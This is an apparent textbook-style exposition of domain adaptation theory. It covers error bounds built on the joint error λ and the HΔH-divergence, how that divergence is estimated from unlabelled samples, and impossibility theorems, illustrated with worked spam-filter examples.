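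When the input distributions differ, the average difference can be larger than λ. Computing the average difference requires values of f_S on target inputs and f_T on source inputs, even for inputs that the function's own domain never produces. In the example with separate domains, the source rule "1 above −½" labels every target input 1 and is wrong on half of them, but no source data could support or contradict the rule there. λ uses f_S only on source inputs and f_T only on target inputs, so their values elsewhere don't affect it.

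Zhao and colleagues use the same domains to argue that the label difference can be smaller than λ. For the class of classifiers that output 0 on an interval and 1 elsewhere, they give λ = 1 and a label difference of ½. But λ is actually ½ too, because the classifier that outputs 0 on [−1, −½] has source error 0 and target error ½. Their general claim is still correct, since the noise example has λ = 0.2 and a label difference of 0.

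The lowest target error in H can be 0 even when λ is large. In the extreme case where the new user wants exactly the mail that everyone else calls spam, negating everyone else's filter would suit her perfectly, but λ = 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes from the bound that if the best shared classifier is bad, aligning the input distributions cannot make the target error small. This is right for classifiers with low source error, because the target error of h is at least λ − ε_S(h). It is wrong for H as a whole, since a classifier that does badly on the source may do very well on the target, and a learner with target labels could still find it.

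**The disagreement between the best source and best target classifiers** replaces λ in a bound by Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*. Write h_S* for a classifier in H with the lowest source error and h_T* for one with the lowest target error. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h_T*) + ε_S(h, h_S*) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + ε_S(h_S*, h_T*)

The proof again combines triangle inequalities with Lemma 3, but it uses two intermediate classifiers instead of one. The printed proof ends with the disagreement on target inputs instead of source inputs, but both versions are valid. The source labels affect the bound only through the choice of h_S*, so source noise does not add to it. For identical domains with 10% noise, the bound for the best classifier is 0.10 + 0 + 0 + 0, which is its true target error.

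Mansour and colleagues illustrate the difference with a class H that contains a single classifier h and a labelling function shared by both domains. Their bound is then ε_T(h) + ½ d_HΔH, while the bound with λ is 2ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) + ½ d_HΔH. If ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are equal, the bound with λ includes three times that error. They add that a factor of three can also arise in more realistic situations, especially when the labelling function is far from every classifier in H.

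Neither bound is always better. Let the inputs be uniform on [0, 1] in both domains, and let H contain three classifiers: a outputs 1 on [0, 0.2], b outputs 1 on [0.8, 1], and c always outputs 0. The label is 1 on [0, 0.11] in the source and on [0.89, 1] in the target. The best source classifier is a and the best target classifier is b, each with error 0.09. They disagree on 40% of inputs, so the bound by Mansour and colleagues limits the target error of a to 0.49. The best joint classifier is c, which has error 0.11 in each domain, so λ is 0.22 and the bound with λ gives 0.09 + 0.22 = 0.31, the actual target error of a. The bound with λ is tighter here because it uses the low error of c in both domains, while the other bound uses the disagreement between a and b.

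### Why covariate shift does not make λ small

Under covariate shift, the two domains share one labelling function f, so label disagreement no longer contributes to λ, but noise and the limits of the class H still do. ½λ is the lowest error with which a classifier in H can approximate f on an equal mixture of the two domains. The covariate shift assumption does not determine how small this error is.

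*Generalization Bounds for Representative Domain Adaptation* (2014) describes the favourable case, in which the source and target share a labelling function f that belongs to H, so λ = 0. Both conditions matter. If f lies outside H, one classifier may approximate it well on source inputs and another on target inputs, while no single classifier does both. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues construct a case of covariate shift in which a threshold fits each domain perfectly and the divergence is close to 0, but λ is close to 1.

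The earlier example in which all users count only messages with scores from 5 to 10 as spam shows a milder form of the problem. Suppose the current users' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10. For the new user, 20% of messages are spread evenly from 5 to 10 and the other 80% from 10 to 15. A filter that labels everything above 5 as spam has source error 0 and target error 0.8. A filter that never labels anything as spam has source error 0.5 and target error 0.2. Its combined error of 0.7 is the lowest any threshold can achieve, so λ = 0.7, even though all users agree on every message and no label is noisy.

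A shared rule f can also be easy to learn in one domain and impossible in the other. Mansour and colleagues draw a case in which a straight line separates the two classes of target inputs. The source has further inputs in regions that the target never reaches, and no straight line separates its classes. The best joint linear classifier h* must therefore make errors on the source, so λ is positive.

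Assuming covariate shift helps only if we also know that some classifier in H is close to the shared labeling rule on the inputs of both domains, which is again an assumption about λ.

### Choosing the hypothesis class

Because λ is a minimum over H, adding classifiers to H can lower λ but never raise it. This is the opposite of the effect on the divergence. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes the bound as a trade-off between the accuracy of the chosen classifier, the complexity of H, and the inability of classifiers in H to distinguish the domains. Redko and colleagues illustrate how the divergence depends on H by drawing one adaptation problem with linear and then nonlinear classifiers, which gives two values of the divergence for the same data.

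Zhao and colleagues point out that in the least flexible case, where H contains only the two constant classifiers, the divergence is 0 for any two domains, because two constants either always agree or always disagree. Such a class is useless for prediction, so λ is typically large.

A numerical example shows the effect of a growing class. It divides [0, 1] into 100 equal cells. The source is three times as dense on odd-numbered cells as on even-numbered ones, and the target is the reverse. In both domains the label is 1 above 0.5. The last column of the table gives the bound for a classifier with the lowest source error in its class.

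| Hypothesis class | Lowest source error | ½ d_HΔH | λ | Bound on target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two constant classifiers | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Thresholds | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Unions of up to ten intervals | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| All classifiers | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Two thresholds disagree on a single interval, where the excesses on odd and even cells cancel except for at most one cell. Two unions of ten intervals can disagree on twenty cells, all of them odd, so the differences add up. If the class contains all classifiers, two of them can disagree on every odd cell and no even one. Constant classifiers have zero divergence, but they cannot represent the label.

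The bound is best for thresholds, the smallest class in the table that contains the labelling rule. Larger classes have worse guarantees, although a learner with enough source data would find the correct rule in any of them, because the source has inputs in every cell.

The trade-off is most extreme when the domains share no inputs and H contains every classifier. If the labels are free of noise, some classifier matches the source labels on source inputs and the target labels on target inputs, so λ = 0. But two classifiers can then agree on every source input and disagree on every target input, so ½ d_HΔH = 1. The bound is therefore at least 1 for every h, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway. Restricting H can make the bound informative, as in the earlier example of two opposite quarters of a circle, where every line has to pass through the centre. The guarantee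 there comes entirely from the restriction, which makes a classifier's answers on one quarter determine its answers on the other.

A developer who wants to balance the divergence against λ can observe only the divergence. In the spam example, half the divergence for threshold filters is 0.8, and λ = 0.7. Suppose the provider switches to filters that label a message as spam when its score falls between two limits. The true rule is now in H, so λ falls to 0. The lowest source error is 0 with either class, and half the divergence stays at 0.8 because intervals of scores already capture the whole difference between the two distributions. The bound therefore falls from 1.5 to 0.8, but the developer can't detect this drop from the source labels or the unlabelled mail. The target error can reach 0.8, since a filter with limits 5 and 15 fits the source labels as well as the correct filter with limits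 5 and 10, but errs on 80% of the new user's mail.

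## Estimating the divergence from unlabelled samples

Both divergences compare the probabilities of sets under D_S and D_T, which the provider does not know. It has only samples, so it replaces each probability with the fraction of the sample that falls in the set. This gives the empirical divergences, d̂_H and d̂_HΔH.

As the example with two samples of 1,000 numbers showed, this substitution fails for total variation, but it works when the sets come from a class of finite VC dimension. Lemma 1 in the 2010 article by Ben-David and colleagues adapts a theorem of Kifer and colleagues to show this. For a class of VC dimension v and m unlabelled inputs from each domain, with probability at least 1 − δ,

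d_H(D_S, D_T) ≤ d̂_H + 4 √( ( v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ) ) / m )

For threshold classifiers (v = 1), 1,000 inputs per domain and δ = 0.05, the allowance for sampling error is 0.43. This is cautious, since the empirical divergence between two samples of that size from the same distribution exceeds 0.12 only about 5% of the time.

Theorem 2 of the article puts the empirical HΔH-divergence into the bound. With the same probability, for every h in H,

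ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂_HΔH + 4 √( ( 2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ) ) / m ) + λ

The printed constant of 4 in the sampling term is valid but could be reduced to 2, because the bound uses half the divergence and so needs only half of Lemma 1's allowance for sampling error.

The factor 2v comes from the claim that the VC dimension of HΔH is at most twice that of H, which is false for general classes. Ben-David and colleagues argue that a threshold network with two hidden units can represent any disagreement between two classifiers, but a single threshold unit cannot compute the exclusive or of its two inputs. For a counterexample to the claim, take five inputs and eleven classifiers that label them 00000, 00100, 10010, 10110, 01000, 00010, 01010, 00001, 10001, 01001 and 11001. No three inputs receive all eight labellings, so the VC dimension of H is 2. The exclusive ors of pairs from this list include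 all 32 labellings of the five inputs, so HΔH has VC dimension 5.

For any class H of VC dimension v, HΔH has VC dimension below about 9.4v. H can label n points in at most (en/v)^v ways, so HΔH can label them in at most the square of that number. Shattering the points requires all 2^n labellings, and the square is less than 2^n once n reaches about 9.4v.

The theorem still holds because guarantees of this kind use the VC dimension v only to bound the number of ways a class can label the 2m sampled points. That bound is roughly (2m)^v, so pairs of classifiers produce at most (2m)^(2v) disagreement patterns, and the logarithm of this number is the 2v ln(2m) in the formula.

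### How many inputs the guarantee needs

For a linear classifier on 1,600 word features, v = 1,601. The table gives the sampling term for δ = 0.05.

| | Printed constant, 4 | Halved constant, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling term with 5,000 inputs per domain | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Inputs per domain for a term of 0.1 | 98 million | 23 million |

Half the divergence cannot exceed 1, so a sampling term of 9.7 makes the bound vacuous. With the printed constant, reducing the term to 1 takes about 730,000 inputs per domain. In their experiments on product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues left the term out because they considered their sample of 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled documents per domain large. By their theorem, the sample was far too small to justify this, but the theorem allows for the worst possible distributions, so the actual sampling error may have been much lower.

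In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Based on Source-guided Discrepancy*, Kuroki, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2018) replace the VC dimension with Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a class of functions can fit random labels on inputs from the actual distribution. With 5,000 inputs per domain, the part of their sampling error that does not depend on the class is only 0.04. The rest depends on the Rademacher complexity. For linear functions with bounded weights, they bound this complexity by a quantity that does not grow with the number of features.

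That limit does not apply to classification error. Dividing every weight by ten leaves the classifications unchanged but divides the limit by a hundred, so the limit cannot describe how well the classifiers fit random labels. A linear classifier with many features therefore still needs a large sample, unless something else is known about the inputs.

### From a trained separator to a distance

d̂_H is defined over every classifier in H, but Lemma 2 of the 2010 article reduces computing it to an ordinary classification problem. The provider takes m source messages and m target messages, ignoring whether they are spam. It labels every source message 0 and every target message 1, then trains a classifier from H to predict these domain labels. The classifier's error gives the distance.

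Let a be the fraction of source messages that the separator labels 1, and b the fraction of target messages that it labels 1. Its mistakes are the source messages labelled 1 and the target messages labelled 0, so with samples of equal size its error is

err = ½ ( a + 1 − b )

and therefore b − a = 1 − 2·err. The empirical H-divergence is twice the largest absolute difference between a and b. If H contains the negation of each of its members, a classifier with b below a has a negation with the opposite difference, so the absolute value can be dropped. The largest difference then belongs to the classifier with the lowest error:

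d̂_H = 2 ( 1 − 2 · min err )

Suppose the separator labels 1,000 of 5,000 source messages and 3,500 of 5,000 target messages as target. It makes 1,000 + 1,500 = 2,500 mistakes on 10,000 messages, so err = 0.25 and the distance is 1. The distance is 0 for a separator that does no better than guessing (err = 0.5) and 2 for a perfect one (err = 0).

The formula assumes that both domains count equally. With 9,000 source messages and 1,000 target messages, a classifier that labels every message "source" is wrong on only 10% of them, which would give a distance of 1.6. Averaging the error rates on the two domains instead gives an error of 0.5 and a distance of 0.

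### Why the estimate is too low

The lemma requires the classifier with the lowest error. Ben-David and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that, for arbitrary distributions, even approximating the error of the best separating hyperplane is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known or expected. They instead trained a linear separator by minimizing a smooth convex upper bound on the error. The proxy A-distance is 2(1 − 2·err), where err is the error of this separator.

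A trained separator's error is at least that of the best separator, so the proxy distance computed from it is at most d̂_H. If the best hyperplane has an error of 0.15 and training finds one with an error of 0.25, the proxy is 1 while d̂_H is 1.4. The proxy can underestimate d̂_HΔH by even more, because d̂_H can be far below d̂_HΔH, as in the earlier example with four inputs.

An upper bound on target error needs an upper estimate of the divergence, but the proxy underestimates it. Ben-David and colleagues state that the proxy gives no valid upper bound on target error, and the 2010 article repeats the warning. A valid upper estimate of d̂_H would require a proof that no classifier in H can separate the samples with less than some stated error. For d̂_HΔH, the proof would have to cover every pair of classifiers in H.

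Overfitting, by contrast, makes the estimate too high. Suppose the provider draws 800 messages from each of two identical continuous distributions over 1,600 features. With probability 1, some linear classifier separates the 1,600 points perfectly, so d̂_H = 2 although d_H = 0. Testing the classifier on fresh messages removes this error. Apart from sampling error, the result then cannot exceed d_H, because d_H uses the largest difference between the domains that any classifier in the class can achieve.

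### The part-of-speech experiment

Ben-David and colleagues used the proxy to compare three ways of representing words for a part-of-speech tagger. They trained the tagger on 100 labelled sentences (about 2,500 words) from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested it on biomedical abstracts. To estimate the distance, they used 500,000 unlabelled words from each domain.

The original representation had 3 million binary features. A random projection reduced these to 200, each a randomly weighted sum of the originals. Structural correspondence learning, a method by Blitzer and co-authors, also produced 200 features. It picks "pivot" features that occur often in both domains, describes other features by how often they occur with the pivots, and compresses the resulting table of counts. Features that tend to occur with the same pivots then have similar representations, even if each occurs in only one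 domain.

| Representation | Training loss on source | Proxy A-distance | Separator's error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 0.051 | 0.253 |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 0.444 | 0.561 |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.07 | 0.211 | 0.447 | 0.216 |

The separator's error follows from the distance by the formula above. A linear classifier could tell financial from biomedical text about 95% of the time with the original features, but only about 55% of the time after either projection.

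In the paper's table, the tagger with random projections has an error rate of 0.561, against 0.253 for the one with the original features. The paper's text instead describes the tagger with random projections as having a much lower error rate, but the table is consistent with the paper's remark that the random projections revealed no useful structure.

A small distance is not enough to ensure a low target error. The two projections have almost the same distance, but one tagger has more than twice the target error of the other. The random projection discards information that the tagger needs, which raises its training loss. Structural correspondence learning keeps both the distance and the training loss low and has the lowest target error, as the theory suggests.

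Adding training loss to distance, as in the 2006 theorem, did not rank the three representations correctly. The sum is 1.80 for the original features, 0.48 for the random projection and 0.28 for structural correspondence learning. This puts the original features last, although their target error is less than half that of the random projection. The result does not contradict the theorem, because an upper bound of 1.80 is compatible with any error rate and the sum omits λ.

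The sampling allowance for d_H is also large here. With 200 features and 500,000 words per domain, it is about 0.30, which is more than either of the two small distances in the table.

### Searching for the pair that disagrees most

Estimating d_HΔH itself requires searching over pairs of classifiers. For classification error, Mansour and colleagues gave an algorithm only for one-dimensional inputs. Kuroki and colleagues gave one for higher dimensions by relaxing the search to a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem. Its running time grows with the eighth power of the combined number of inputs and features, so doubling both multiplies the time by 256. They found the computation impractical even with 200 two-dimensional points per domain.

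Their alternative, the source-guided discrepancy, fixes one member of the pair at the best source classifier h_S*:

S-disc = sup_{h∈H} |ε_T(h, h_S*) − ε_S(h, h_S*)|

This quantity never exceeds ½ d_HΔH, because it covers fewer pairs of classifiers. In the earlier threshold example with a true threshold of 0.5, it is half as large. It can replace ½ d_HΔH in the version of Mansour and colleagues' bound that uses the disagreement between the best source and best target classifiers on target inputs. Computing that disagreement still requires target labels.

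The estimate takes three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled source data.
2. Give each source input the label that this classifier predicts, and each target input the opposite label.
3. Train another classifier on these artificial labels, with equal total weight on each domain.

The classifier from the last step is trained to agree with the original one on the source and disagree with it on the target. If the two disagree on 10% of source inputs and 40% of target inputs, the estimate is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. With a standard training method, training time grows with the cube of the number of inputs.

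Kuroki and colleagues give an example in which the H-divergence is smaller for the less suitable of two sources. The target has two classes of points, centred at (−5, −3) and (5, −3). One source has its classes directly below these, at (−5, −5) and (5, −5). The other has its classes at (0, 3) and (2, −3), so the boundary of a classifier that fits it runs in the wrong direction for the target.

| Source | Estimated ½ d_H | Estimated S-disc | Target error after training on this source |
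|---|---|---|---|
| Directly below the target | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Different boundary | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

A horizontal line separates the first source from the target fairly well, which makes d_H large, but the vertical shift does not affect the classification task. The S-disc ranks the sources correctly because it uses the source labels.

It is still a lower estimate because the last step again minimizes a convex loss instead of the error. For the source directly below the target, the line through (−5, −4) and (5, −8) disagrees with the vertical boundary on about 41% of the target distribution and 9% of the source distribution. The true S-disc is therefore at least 0.32, so the reported 0.27 is too low.

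In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) fix one member of the pair as h, the classifier whose target error they want to bound. They train the other, a "critic" h′, to maximise ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′). Because the calculation concerns only one pair, its sampling allowance does not depend on the VC dimension. With 5,000 inputs per domain and δ = 0.05, the allowance is 0.04 if they evaluate the critic on inputs not used to train it. The bound also requires the assumption that the critic's difference is at least as large as the difference obtained by replacing h′ with the true labels.

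This assumption depends on the quality of the search. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the training loss used by Rosenfeld and Garg can lead to the wrong critic when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted model. The critic should disagree with h wherever inputs are more common in the target than in the source. With ten classes, the loss makes it agree with h wherever the source density is between 56% and 100% of the target density.

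Marchant and colleagues propose a loss without this fault. Using it gave the larger difference in almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and shift from image datasets. They could compare the losses only with each other, because nobody can compute the true maximum. An underestimate makes the error bound look tighter than it is. When δ was small, the bound computed with either loss failed more often than its stated probability allowed.

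### Neural networks

Neural networks can easily separate the domains, so the proxy stops being informative. Rosenfeld and Garg emphasize that if H contains a constant classifier and one that separates the domains perfectly, the divergence is at its maximum and the bound is vacuous, however well h performs on the target.

Even simple separators can reach this point on images. Kuroki and colleagues used logistic regression to compare handwritten digits with versions of the digits on photographic backgrounds, some of which they had corrupted with noise. The estimated H-divergence was always at its maximum, so it did not distinguish the clean sources from the noisy ones.

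A network can also separate samples that come from the same distribution, by memorizing them. *Domain Discrepancy Measure for Complex Models in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) estimated the divergence between identical domains of handwritten digits, where the correct answer is 0. On a scale from 0 to 1, a linear separator gave 0.12 and a small neural network gave 0.88. The S-disc with the network gave 0.84. The paper proposes measuring how often two classifiers disagree on the target, one trained on source labels alone and the other also on unlabelled target data. This gave 0.01, but the corresponding bound has another term that requires target labels.

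The estimate is not a guarantee, even when the classifier memorizes the samples or separates them easily. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, note that an approximate search over a class of networks gives a lower estimate of the divergence, while a bound needs an upper one. They reviewed 25 papers with bounds for domain adaptation and found that none had computed its full bound.

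More recently, Marchant and colleagues narrowed the search in their tests of error bounds by keeping the trained network's features fixed and letting the critic change only a linear layer on top. This limits memorization and makes the search manageable, but the result covers only disagreements that such a layer can express.

An underestimate of the divergence is enough to detect that the domains differ, because a large difference on fresh inputs is evidence of a shift even if a better critic would find a larger one. Marchant and colleagues tested this with critics built from decision trees, on heart-disease records with five levels of severity. With only ten target records, their loss raised the probability of ranking a shifted sample above an unshifted one from 0.82 to 0.91.

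## Why unlabelled target data cannot reveal the joint error

The obstacles to estimating the divergence are practical. A provider with unlimited unlabelled mail and unlimited computing time could find the HΔH-divergence exactly. It still would not know the joint error λ, for these reasons:

1. λ includes a target error, so it depends on the target labels.
2. The provider has labelled source messages and unlabelled target messages. The distribution of these data depends on D_S, f_S and D_T, but not on f_T.
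3. Two cases can share D_S, f_S and D_T and still have very different values of λ, because their target labels differ.

The data then have the same distribution in both cases, so any method's estimates of λ do too. They therefore cannot be close to both values of λ. Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable.

Only the last premise needs proof, since the others follow from the definitions. If the available data restricted f_T tightly enough, the provider could work out λ without any target labels.

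### Alternating points

Ben-David and colleagues give an example in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. It has 2N points on a line, alternating between target and source, with a target point on the far left. Each domain is uniform on its own N points, and every source point has label 0. H contains the threshold classifiers that output 1 below some value t and 0 from t upwards, including one that outputs 0 on every point and one that outputs 1 on every point.

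Two thresholds disagree on an interval. Source and target points alternate, so the numbers of each in any interval differ by at most one, and half the divergence is 1/N.

If all the target labels are 0, the classifier that always outputs 0 is right everywhere, so λ = 0. If they are all 1 instead, a classifier that outputs 1 on the first k target points also outputs 1 on the k − 1 source points between them. It is wrong on N − k target points and at least k − 1 source points, so it makes at least N − 1 mistakes in total. Therefore λ = 1 − 1/N.

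For N = 100, the terms of the bound for the classifier that always outputs 0 are as follows.

| | Target labels all 0 | Target labels all 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0 | 0 |
| ½ d_HΔH | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| λ | 0 | 0.99 |
| Bound on target error | 0.01 | 1 |
| Actual target error | 0 | 1 |

When the target labels are all 1, the bound is exact: 0 + 0.01 + 0.99 = 1. The learner's data are the same in both columns, so any estimate of λ computed from them is off by at least 0.495 in one of the two cases. Always guessing 0.495 without using the data achieves the same worst-case error. This error approaches ½ as N grows.

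The values printed in the paper are approximate. Its figure has six points per domain with a spacing of ξ = 2/23, so half the divergence is exactly 1/6 and λ is exactly 5/6. The paper's formulas, ξ for the divergence and 1 − ξ for λ, give about 0.09 and 0.91. This difference doesn't affect the argument, because the exact and printed values have the same limits as the number of points grows.

The covariate shift assumption does not help here, because no input occurs in both domains and a single labelling function can therefore give the target points any labels. Ben-David and colleagues add that the same difficulty is likely in realistic problems with far more possible inputs than examples. The two samples then rarely share an input, and any labels on them are consistent with covariate shift.

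The argument does not depend on thresholds or alternating points. Take any source domain and any target input distribution, and let h_S* be the best source classifier in H, with source error e. If the target labels agree with h_S* everywhere, then λ = e. If they are the opposite of h_S* everywhere, a classifier h errs on the target exactly where it agrees with h_S*. Lemma 3 and the triangle inequality then give, for every h in H,

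ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + 1 − ε_T(h, h_S*)

≥ ε_S(h) + 1 − ε_S(h, h_S*) − ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T)

≥ 1 − e − ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T)

so λ is at least 1 − e − ½ d_HΔH. Suppose the best filter errs on 4% of source mail and half the divergence is 0.05. Then λ is 0.04 if the new user's labels agree with that filter, and at least 0.91 if she wants exactly the messages it calls spam. The gap between the two values is widest when the source error and the divergence are small, which is also when the rest of the bound looks most favourable. If the domains share no inputs, both labellings are compatible with covariate shift.

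### Two impossibility theorems

Ben-David and colleagues prove that no learner can, in general, find a good classifier without knowing λ. In their theorems, a learner is any function that takes m labelled source examples and n unlabelled target inputs and returns a classifier, which need not belong to H.

One theorem shows that covariate shift and a small divergence are not enough. Let H have finite VC dimension over an infinite input space. For every ε > 0 there are a labelled source distribution and a target input distribution such that, for every learner and all sample sizes m and n, some labelling of the target has these properties:

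- d_HΔH is at most ε.
- Covariate shift holds.
- With probability at least ½, the learner's classifier has target error of at least ½.

The input distributions are fixed before the learner and the sample sizes are chosen, so every learner fails on the same pair of distributions, however much data it has. Only the target labelling depends on the learner, and it is always one of two.

For thresholds, the proof uses the alternating points. At each target point, the learner's classifier agrees with exactly one of the labels 0 and 1. Its error if all target labels are 0 and its error if they are all 1 therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. This is true for every possible data set, and the data have the same distribution under both labellings, so under at least one labelling the error is ½ or more with probability at least ½. A learner that flipped a coin for each input would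 have an average error of ½ under either labelling, so no learner has a better worst-case average error than guessing.

For other classes, two large samples from one continuous distribution can replace the alternating points. The samples have no points in common, but because the class has finite VC dimension, any disagreement set contains nearly the same fraction of each sample.

The theorem concerns the absolute target error. With thresholds, the learner also fails relative to the best classifier in H, because H contains a perfect target classifier under either labelling. If H contained only one classifier, there would be no relative failure, because a learner that returned this classifier would always match the best in the class.

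The other theorem shows that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough either. It has the same form, with λ ≤ ε in place of d_HΔH ≤ ε. It requires that, on some part of the input space, the sets that classifiers label 1 are nested and number at least three. Thresholds and linear classifiers satisfy this condition.

The proof builds on the paper's Examples 7 and 8. Example 7, described earlier, has a source uniform on [0, 1] and a target uniform on [0.95, 1], where inputs between 0.85 and 0.95 have label 0 and all others have label 1. Example 8 keeps the source labels and both input distributions but gives every target input the label 0. Ben-David and colleagues use the two examples to test re-weighting, which gives source examples more weight where target inputs are common. The table shows the results in the limit of large samples.

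| | Example 7: target labels all 1 | Example 8: target labels all 0 |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| ½ d_HΔH | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Target error after ordinary training | 1 | 0 |
| Target error after re-weighting | 0 | 1 |

Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.85, so the classifier outputs 0 on the whole target. Re-weighting concentrates on source inputs between 0.95 and 1, all of which have label 1, and moves the threshold to 1. Each method gets every target label right in one example and every target label wrong in the other, and a learner cannot tell from the data which example it faces.

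As printed, Example 8 violates covariate shift, because inputs between 0.95 and 1 have label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target. A learner allowed to assume covariate shift could therefore rule it out. The proof avoids this by using alternating points between 0.95 and 1. The source puts its last 5% of probability on every other point, with label 1, and the target is uniform on the remaining points. The same labelling rule can then hold in both source and target whether the target points are labelled 0 or 1, and λ is still 0.10 in one case and 0.05 in the other.

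An even simpler example uses classifiers that predict 1 below a threshold. Let every source input be 0.2, with label 1, and every target input be 0.8. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 both fit the source, but they give the target opposite labels. Whichever target label is correct, one of the two thresholds has zero error in both domains, so λ = 0. Knowing that λ = 0 therefore does not determine the target label.

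By the original bound, when the divergence and λ are both small, a learner only needs to minimize source error to achieve low target error. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition and is redundant when both hold. They call the two conditions necessary, but only in the sense that no learner has a guarantee without them. Adaptation can still succeed on a particular task with a large λ. In the alternating-points example, a learner that always outputs 1 has no target error in the case where λ = 0.99.

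### When the source covers the target

Both proofs rely on target inputs that the source never produces. If covariate shift holds and the source gives positive probability to every target input, unlimited source data would be enough to determine how each target input is labelled, and therefore λ. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes two ways to get a guarantee under covariate shift, either through this overlap or by knowing the parametric form of the labelling function. Without either, according to the paper, nobody can verify or guarantee that adaptation works, even in a case such as X-rays from two kinds of equipment, where doctors would probably give the same patient the same diagnosis.

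Overlap by itself changes little in practice. Ben-David and colleagues note that their examples still hold if the source gives a very small probability to inputs it never produced before. Suppose the source in the alternating-points example gives the target points a total probability of one in a million. A learner with 10,000 labelled source examples then has a 99% chance of seeing no target point.

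*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that adaptation can be infeasible even when the source covers the target well, because the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the input space grows. Urner (2013) gives the full proof in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*.

Suppose the source is uniform on all n possible inputs and the target is uniform on half of them. Inputs in the target half all have the same label, and the rest have the opposite label. The learner may be given all this information, but not which inputs form the target half or which label they have.

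These conditions seem very favourable. Covariate shift holds, and every target input is at least half as probable under the source as under the target. Let H contain only the two constant classifiers. The divergence is then 0, and one classifier in H has no target error. A single target label would identify it.

Without target labels, the learner has to find an input that occurs in both samples, because the source label of that input is also the label of the whole target. With s source examples and t target examples, the expected number of such matches is st/n. For example, 400 examples from each domain, out of a million possible inputs, give an average of only 0.16 matches. The calculation resembles the birthday paradox, and it makes the required sample size grow with the square root of n. If ε + δ is at most ¼, no learner can guarantee a target error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ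 when

s + t < √(n ln 2) − 1

A million possible inputs therefore require at least about 830 examples, and a trillion require about 830,000. The earlier filter, with 2^1600 possible inputs, would need more than 10^240.

Urner proves the theorem using another problem, in which someone has a sample from each of two unknown distributions and must decide which of them produced a third sample. A successful adaptation method would solve this problem. The person could label the points of one sample 0 and those of the other 1, mix them to form the source data, and use the third sample, except for one held-back point, as unlabelled target data. The label that the trained classifier gives to the held-back point would identify the distribution. But if the two unknown distributions are uniform on separate halves of the input space and no point occurs twice in the three samples, the samples contain no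 information about the answer, and no method can do better than guessing.

Assuming that nearby inputs have the same label, rather than relying on exact matches, can still require a very large number of examples. Urner considers d features with values between 0 and 1 and a label that cannot change within a distance of less than 1/L. The theorem still applies, with (L + 1)^d in place of n, because points on a grid with spacing 1/L can have any labels. For L = 9, the minimum is about 83,000 examples with 10 features and 8.3 billion with 20.

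In this construction λ is always ½, since each constant classifier is wrong on half the source inputs and one of them is right on the whole target. The learner can therefore know λ without knowing which classifier attains it. The constant classifier 0 has a combined error of ½ if the target label is 0 and 3/2 if it is 1, and telling these two cases apart is as hard as the original problem. Urner concludes that even when a small class fits the target, its VC dimension does not limit how many examples a learner needs unless some classifier in the class also fits the source.

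The theorem is weaker than the 2010 results in that enough data would eventually solve the problem. Unlabelled target data also help here, because the learner can use them to identify which source labels are relevant. Ben-David and Urner show that, in related settings, most of the examples a learner needs can be unlabelled target inputs.

### Do such cases occur in practice?

In their 2006 paper, Ben-David and colleagues recognized that λ might be large without the learner noticing. They contrast adaptation with ordinary learning, which doesn't require assuming that some classifier in H fits the labels. If no classifier in a class of finite VC dimension fits them, every classifier in the class has a high error on a large training sample, so the developer can see that the class is unsuitable. In adaptation, a classifier in H can fit the source labels even when every classifier in H has a high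 error on the target, and the training error doesn't reveal this because it is measured only on the source.

They nevertheless "believe that such examples do not occur for realistic domain adaptation problems" when H is rich enough. Their reason is that the labelling function is "similarly simple" in both domains in most problems of interest.

For some tasks this belief is reasonable. Whether a word is a noun depends largely on English grammar, which financial news and biomedical abstracts share. The belief also means that the example with alternating points is not a practical concern. With N = 100 and target labels of 1, the label changes 199 times along the line, and few real tasks behave like that. However, the single rule for both domains has to be simple. Simplicity within each domain is not enough, since the labels in this example are constant in each.

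Even if a single simple rule labels all users' mail, λ can remain undetermined. In the earlier example, the current users' scores stop at 10, while 80% of the new user's mail scores above 10. Two simple rules fit the current users' labels: all messages scoring above 5 are spam, or only those scoring from 5 to 10 are. For threshold filters, λ is 0 under the first rule and 0.7 under the second.

A richer class does not solve this problem. If filters have both a lower and an upper limit, λ is 0 under either rule, but the bound for a filter with no source error is still 0.8.

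The alternating points also show this trade-off. Suppose N = 100, the target labels are all 1, and H contains the classifiers that output 1 on a union of up to k intervals. With k = 10, λ falls to 0.90 but half the divergence rises to 0.20. With k = 100, λ is 0 and half the divergence is 1. The bound for the classifier that always outputs 0 cannot fall below 1, because its target error is 1. A richer H makes a small λ more plausible, but the resulting guarantee may be less useful.

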